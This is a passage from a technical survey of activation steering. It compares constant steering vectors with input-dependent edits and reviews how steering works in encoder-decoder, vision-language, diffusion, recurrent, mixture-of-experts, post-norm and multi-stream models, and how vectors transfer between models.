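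Many separate facts should be harder to teach a model with a constant vector. Suppose we want a language model to learn that "City 12345" is London and "City 67890" is Tokyo. A LoRA can use the name in the activations to add a different vector for each city. A vector added everywhere would work only if the later layers already treated these two arbitrary numbers differently in the right way, which is unlikely. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a vector for one city and adding it only where the name appeared.

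A constant vector is also limited when few layers come after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector added after the last block favours the word "Step", but adding "Step" to the end of the prompt worked better when the model always chose the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector kept pushing in the same direction after the first word, when the model no longer needed it. If the vector had been added at an earlier layer, later layers could have responded to it differently at each position.

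A constant vector is therefore a reasonable choice when the model needs roughly the same push on every input, such as towards a language, a concept or an answer format. It can also work for complicated tasks if the model already has most of the skills and the later layers can adapt the push to the prompt. An input-dependent change is a better choice when the model needs to learn many new facts, or when inputs that the later layers don't distinguish need different treatment.

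The good results for vectors may also reflect something about reinforcement learning. Nearly all the close matches in mathematics and image generation involved reinforcement learning, whereas DreamBooth trains on examples of what the model should produce. Adila and colleagues also trained on examples, and their constant vectors usually fell further short of full fine-tuning than their input-dependent adapters did. Meral and colleagues leave open whether the rewards they studied need no new input-dependent computation, or whether current reinforcement learning methods cannot teach it.

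## Does the method carry over to other architectures?

Researchers have changed the behaviour of image generators, recurrent language models and mixture-of-experts models by adding vectors to their activations, much as they do with ordinary language models. Almost all of these systems have a residual stream, so the results are weak evidence about networks without one. Newer designs that replace the single stream with several are harder cases. A vector made for one model generally can't be reused in an unrelated one.

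### Three meanings of "architecture-agnostic"

Calling activation steering "architecture-agnostic" can mean that the operation is defined for any layer that outputs a vector, which algebra is enough to show. It can also mean that adding a vector changes behaviour predictably in other kinds of network, but only experiments can establish that. The strongest claim is that the same vector works in another model. This generally fails unless the vector is first translated into that model's coordinates.

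The same bias identity holds for a linear layer in any network, with or without residual connections. Where there are residual connections, they determine what happens to the shift after that layer.

With a skip path, the next layer passes v on and adds its own response. Without one, a layer F outputs only F(h), and the shift becomes F(h + v) − F(h). For a small v, the change after n layers is roughly

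Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁v

where a residual network would have a factor of (I + J) for each layer. If a single layer removes the vector, no later layer can recover it. In the width-two model, for example, adding (1, 1) doesn't change the MLP's output. Without the skip path, everything after that MLP would be the same as in an unsteered run. With it, the (1, 1) is still in the stream for later layers to use.

The formula h + αv needs little adjustment in new settings. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a difference of means for robot controllers, computed from successful and failed attempts at a task. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes adding emotion vectors to the layer outputs of a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Each vector is scaled by the median norm of the residual stream at that layer. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes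 steering a particle physics transformer by adding a vector only to the two tokens that represent muons, to try to change the mass computed for the pair. Researchers still have to choose the tokens, layer and strength separately for each model.

### Encoder-decoder and vision-language models

An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's final vectors. Each stack has its own residual stream, so anyone steering the model has to choose a stack as well as a layer for the injection.

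*Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, a 2023 blog post, describes tests on two small encoder-decoder models. The 80-million-parameter model listed the ingredients of a dish, and the 250-million-parameter model described how someone would feel in a given situation. The experimenter ran the model on one input, saved its activations after a chosen encoder block, and added a multiple of them to the activations of a second input at the same point.

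After four of eight blocks, adding the activations for chicken pie to those for tacos at a strength of 0.1 left the taco ingredients unchanged. At a strength of 1, the list began with chicken, tortillas and lettuce. At 10, it was nearly the recipe for the pie, presumably because the pie's activations then made up most of the sum. Mixing "winning a poetry competition" with "breaking a leg" at a strength of 1 produced pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph". Adding activations in the decoder worked much less well and often led to grammatical errors. The experimenter suspects this is because the encoder represents the meaning of the input, while the decoder already depends on that representation.

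These are selected examples without scores. The added activations differ across positions, and nothing is subtracted from them, so the method is closer to blending two prompts than to adding one steering vector.

*Line of Sight* is a more systematic study of LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images. The researchers computed 50 steering vectors, each for a random pair of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each class, they averaged the stream over all the image positions, and the difference between the two averages was the steering vector. They added this vector at every image position, and GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target class.

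*Line of Sight* reports that steering had predictable effects, which also depended on the original picture. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the scene outdoors. But vectors computed from text worked no better than random ones, whether the researchers subtracted the unembedding vectors of the two class names or the model's activations on those names. A direction computed from the word "pizza" may therefore be useless for steering a picture, even within one model.

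LLaVA-Next feeds image vectors into an ordinary decoder-only language model, so steering it tests the method on a new kind of input more than on a new architecture.

### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers generate images. As described in the comparison with reinforcement learning, Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning in these models. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) instead uses differences of means to remove unwanted content from the images of Flux.1, a 12-billion-parameter model. Many of Flux.1's blocks keep separate residual streams for text and image tokens, which interact through attention. *SHIFT* steers the text stream after these blocks.

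Konovalova and colleagues give a derivation for this choice. Suppose we run the model on a source prompt and a target prompt. In the source run, the text stream enters a block as X and the block adds R, so the output is X + R. In the target run, the stream enters as X* and the block adds R*, so the output is X* + R*.

If we steer only the part that the block adds, using the difference R* − R, the output becomes

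X + R + (R* − R) = X + R*

This misses the target by X* − X, the difference that was already there when the stream entered the block. If we instead measure the difference between the whole outputs and add that, we get

X + R + [(X* + R*) − (X + R)] = X* + R*

which is exactly the target. For example, let X = 1, R = 2, X* = 4 and R* = 3. The source output is 3 and the target is 7. Steering the added part gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is 3 too low, while adding the whole difference of 4 gives 7.

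This is a good argument for measuring the vector at the block's output, but it doesn't show that you have to add it there. Adding 4 to R would also give 7. The match is also exact only for one pair and one steered block. SHIFT averages over many pairs, sets the length of each vector separately, and steers several blocks, which could push the stream past its target.

Konovalova and colleagues compared steering the block's output with steering the attention output for text tokens. They used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and counted instances of nudity with a detector. They measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

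| What they steered | Strength | Detections | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 612 | 31.6 |
| Attention output | 250 | 122 | 33.9 |
| Attention output | 500 | 97 | 34.5 |
| Block output | 25 | 112 | 32.1 |
| Block output | 30 | 85 | 32.3 |

Steering the block output removed about as much as steering attention, or more, with less damage to other images. In a second test, which removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, both sites suppressed Snoopy about equally, but steering attention changed pictures of ordinary dogs more, with an FID of 56 from the unsteered pictures compared with 37 for the block output. These results support steering the block output, but they don't directly test the derivation, because attention is only one part of what a block adds.

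The full method is more complicated than a bias shift. It computes a separate vector for each text position, and the strength depends on how relevant the concept is to the prompt and on a classifier's estimate of whether the concept is still present. It also steers a summary of the prompt that affects every block, but most of the effect came from the residual stream. Steering the summary alone reduced the score for how well the pictures matched "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 26.5, while steering the blocks as well reduced it to 18.7.

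### Recurrent and state-space models

A transformer attends to the saved keys and values of all earlier tokens. A recurrent model instead carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next, updating it at each step. Modern examples are RWKV and the state-space model Mamba. At each token, their layers still add to a residual stream, so one can use the ordinary steering method without changes.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this with the seven behaviours and multiple-choice questions from Contrastive Activation Addition. They took a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer pretrained on the same text, and compared them after training both on the same chat data. They compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2 in the same way.

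Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. In RWKV, the effects for some behaviours were smaller than in Llama 2 but steadier across steering strengths. These results don't support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because their states are compressed. Paulo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each strength, which makes all the models look more steerable than they would be at one fixed layer.

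The state offers a second injection point. One can compute a difference of means from the states and add it to the state instead of the stream. A single addition then lasts for a while. If the state keeps 90 percent of its value at each token, an addition of 1 is still 0.9 one token later and about 0.35 after ten. (In Mamba, how much the state keeps depends on the input.)

Paulo and colleagues made a state vector from the prompts "Use French." and "Write in English." They added half of this vector once, just before RWKV began a story about dogs, and the model wrote in French. On the multiple-choice questions, steering the state and the stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the two added together. They suggest this is because steering the stream already changes the state.

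Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steer by multiplying selected activations inside a Mamba block by 2 or 5, instead of adding a vector. In a model with 130 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 84 to 92 percent on finding a fact hidden in a long text, and they report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks. However, they selected 668 of the 768 candidates in Mamba, so the edit is not very narrow. Multiplication also changes large activations more than small ones, so these gains are not evidence that adding a constant vector would help.

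### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace the MLP in each block with a mixture of experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a typical version, in which each layer has eight MLPs, called experts. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts for each token. The two highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer outputs a weighted average of their results.

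In a mixture-of-experts model, an added vector can change which experts process a token. If the router's matrix is R, adding v to its input changes the scores by Rv. Suppose the router has one place left to fill, and the top two remaining experts score 1.00 and 0.98. If steering raises only the lower score, by 0.03, the router picks that expert instead, and the layer's output may jump. The Jacobian approximation doesn't cover such a jump, however small the vector is.

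In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) try to steer a model without changing which experts the router chooses. They first found that adding a fixed prefix that makes the model refuse coding or translation requests changed the routing only slightly, while switching between coding and translation changed it much more. They conclude that routing depends mainly on the topic, so a change in behaviour doesn't need different experts.

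Their method removes the part of the vector that affects the router. If the rows of R span a subspace and Q is a matrix whose perpendicular, unit-length columns span the same subspace, the new vector is

v − QQᵀv

Multiplying the adjusted steering vector by the router matrix R gives zero, so the expert scores stay the same. With eight experts, the adjustment removes at most eight of the thousands of directions in the stream.

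The guarantee holds only for the router that receives the edited activation. The vector also affects the outputs of later layers, which can change the scores of later routers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also run the model without steering and use the saved activations to reset the scores at selected layers. This correction depends on the input, so the full method isn't a constant addition to the stream.

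The researchers tested six models and computed the difference between groups of activations in several ways. The table shows averages for a plain difference of means and for their best version, which reshapes the difference according to how the activations in each group vary. RepE is an earlier steering method that doesn't protect the routing. "New fact" is the share of cases in which the model preferred a false statement the researchers wanted to teach it, and "neighbouring facts" is the share of related facts it still got right.

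| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | New fact | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Difference of means, routing protected | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Best version, routing protected | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is substantial, and all six models improved. The results for editing facts are much less useful. If we wanted the model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an edit like this would probably move other Paris landmarks there too, as we would expect from a vector that pushes every related prompt in the same direction. RepE also differs from the other methods in how it chooses its vector, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from protecting the routing.

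Steering can also act on the router. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes raising the middle-layer router scores of experts associated with English or Chinese when the model processes other languages. The increase depends on each expert's original score, so the edit varies with the input, unlike a constant vector added to the residual stream.

### Models that normalise the stream itself

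In a post-norm model, such as BERT or the original transformer, each layer computes

x′ = N(x + F(x))

so the skip path also passes through the normalisation N. We can add a vector before or after N. If we add it after N, the next layer receives the whole vector, but the normalisation after that layer rescales it and removes the part that points along the stream.

Suppose each layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to everything already in the stream and as long as the stream was at the start. In a post-norm model, each layer then lengthens the stream by a factor of √2, and the normalisation divides everything, including the steering vector v, by the same factor. After twelve layers, the skip path delivers only 1/64 of v, while the stream is as long as it was at the start. In a pre-norm model, v keeps its full length and the stream grows to √13 times its original length, so v's length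 relative to the stream falls only to about 1/3.6 of its starting value. Real layers are less regular, and their responses to v may strengthen it in either design, but the skip path carries less of v in a post-norm model.

Steering may still work in a post-norm model. BitFit's results suggest that constant shifts can be very effective in BERT, although it changes biases throughout the model, so no single shift has to persist through many layers. Paulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether post-norm models refine a prediction gradually from layer to layer, as their methods for reading intermediate predictions assume. A direct test would compare the effects of the same vector, scaled to the length of the stream, in matched pre-norm and post-norm models.

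### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams of width d. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their use in a major family of language models, so this is no longer a purely experimental design. If the rows of the matrix X are the streams, a layer computes

X′ = AX + cᵀF(pX)

The row of weights p combines the streams into one vector for the layer to process. The weights in c distribute the layer's output back to the streams, and the matrix A mixes the streams with each other. In DeepSeek's version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the entries of A are nonnegative and each row and column sums to one.

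With several streams, "adding a vector to the stream" is ambiguous. We could add v to one stream, to all of them, or to the layer's output before c distributes it. Only the last corresponds to shifting the layer's output bias. If c depends on the input, even a constant shift of that bias will change the streams by different amounts for different tokens.

Under the constraint on A, if we add v to every stream, the skip path passes it on unchanged, because each row of A averages copies of the same vector. If we add v to only one stream, the mixing spreads it across the streams but preserves the total. For example, with two streams and a matrix A whose rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the streams hold 0.9v and 0.1v after one layer, and about 0.55v and 0.45v after ten. Adding v to all streams is therefore the closest equivalent to ordinary steering, although each layer still receives v multiplied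 by the sum of the weights in p.

In practice, the streams may mix very little. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, the largest entry in a typical row of A stayed close to one. A vector added to one stream would then mostly stay in that stream, and its effect would depend on how strongly later layers read from it.

The streams also differ in importance. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3, and deleted two streams at a time. After they deleted streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84 percent of the resulting change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 59 percent. Patching activations from another prompt into streams 0 and 2 changed the predictions more than patching them into streams 1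 and 3.

These tests show that the choice of stream matters, but Peng and colleagues deleted and replaced activations rather than adding steering vectors. When they deleted streams, they also held the mixing weights at their values from an ordinary run. During normal steering, an added vector could change those weights, much as it can change the choice of experts. Their model was also weak, answering only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts well enough for the usual kind of patching test. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) says research into how trained models use their streams has only recently begun.

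### Attention over earlier layers

In some other designs, each layer's input is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier layers, with softmax weights that sum to one. If we add v to one layer's output, a later layer that gives that output a weight of 0.1 receives only 0.1v. The added vector can also change the weights.

To imitate ordinary steering, we could add v to the input of every later layer. Adding v to all the earlier outputs would have the same effect, as long as the weights stayed the same, because shifting every vector in a weighted average by v also shifts the average by v. These predictions follow from the formula, but we would need experiments to find out whether they lead to useful steering.

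*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) uses attention weights over layers to divide a steering vector's total strength among several layers. A small set of trained parameters determines each layer's score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. The steered model doesn't need to use attention over layers itself, so the method addresses the choice of layers in general and doesn't settle how to steer models that use such attention.

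### Reusing a vector in another model

A steering vector from a model of width 4,096 can't be added to the residual stream of a model of width 2,048. Equal widths aren't enough, because nothing in the architecture makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. If we swap the two coordinates of the width-two model and adjust its matrices to match, it computes the same function, but the steering vector (0, 1) has to become (1, 0) to have the same effect.

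Related models are an exception, as we saw when vectors transferred between base and instruction-tuned language models. Konovalova and colleagues found the same with two versions of Flux.1, one of which is distilled to make images in fewer steps. In the slower version, vectors computed from its own activations reduced nudity detections from 605 to 152, and vectors from the faster version reduced them to 156. The vectors probably needed no translation because the two models share an origin.

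In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) trained linear maps from one model's activations to those of an unrelated model. They paired five "teacher" models with four smaller "students". For each pair, they ran both models on the same questions and fitted a matrix W and a vector b so that Wh + b predicted the student's activation from the teacher's activation h.

They then looked at questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't. With s as the student's activation and t as the translated activation of the teacher, rescaled to the same length, they replaced s by

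(1 − α)s + αt

At α = 1, this is patching with the teacher's translated activation. Below 1, it mixes that activation with the student's own, and above 1, it subtracts some of the student's activation. This is quite different from adding a fixed vector, because the change depends on both models' activations and the teacher has to process every question.

The method corrected between 14 and 50 percent of these answers on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair, and between 8.5 and 43.3 percent on GSM8K. These figures are optimistic, because each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for that pair. Armstrong and colleagues report an R² of about 0.50 for the fit on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on GSM8K, but at one fixed depth the averages were only 0.34 and 0.26. The quality of the fit was almost uncorrelated with the share of answers corrected (about −0.07).

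The same kind of map could in principle translate a steering vector. Adding v to the teacher's activation changes the translated activation by

W(h + v) + b − (Wh + b) = Wv

so Wv would be the corresponding vector for the student. Substituting whole activations doesn't test whether Wv would steer, and the map is also less general than this formula suggests. When Armstrong and colleagues applied maps fitted on TruthfulQA to mathematics problems, the average R² fell to −3.83, far worse than predicting the average activation every time. In the other direction it was −1.73. Anyone who wants to translate a steering vector would therefore probably have to fit the map on the kind of text they intend to steer, and then test the translated vector in the new model.
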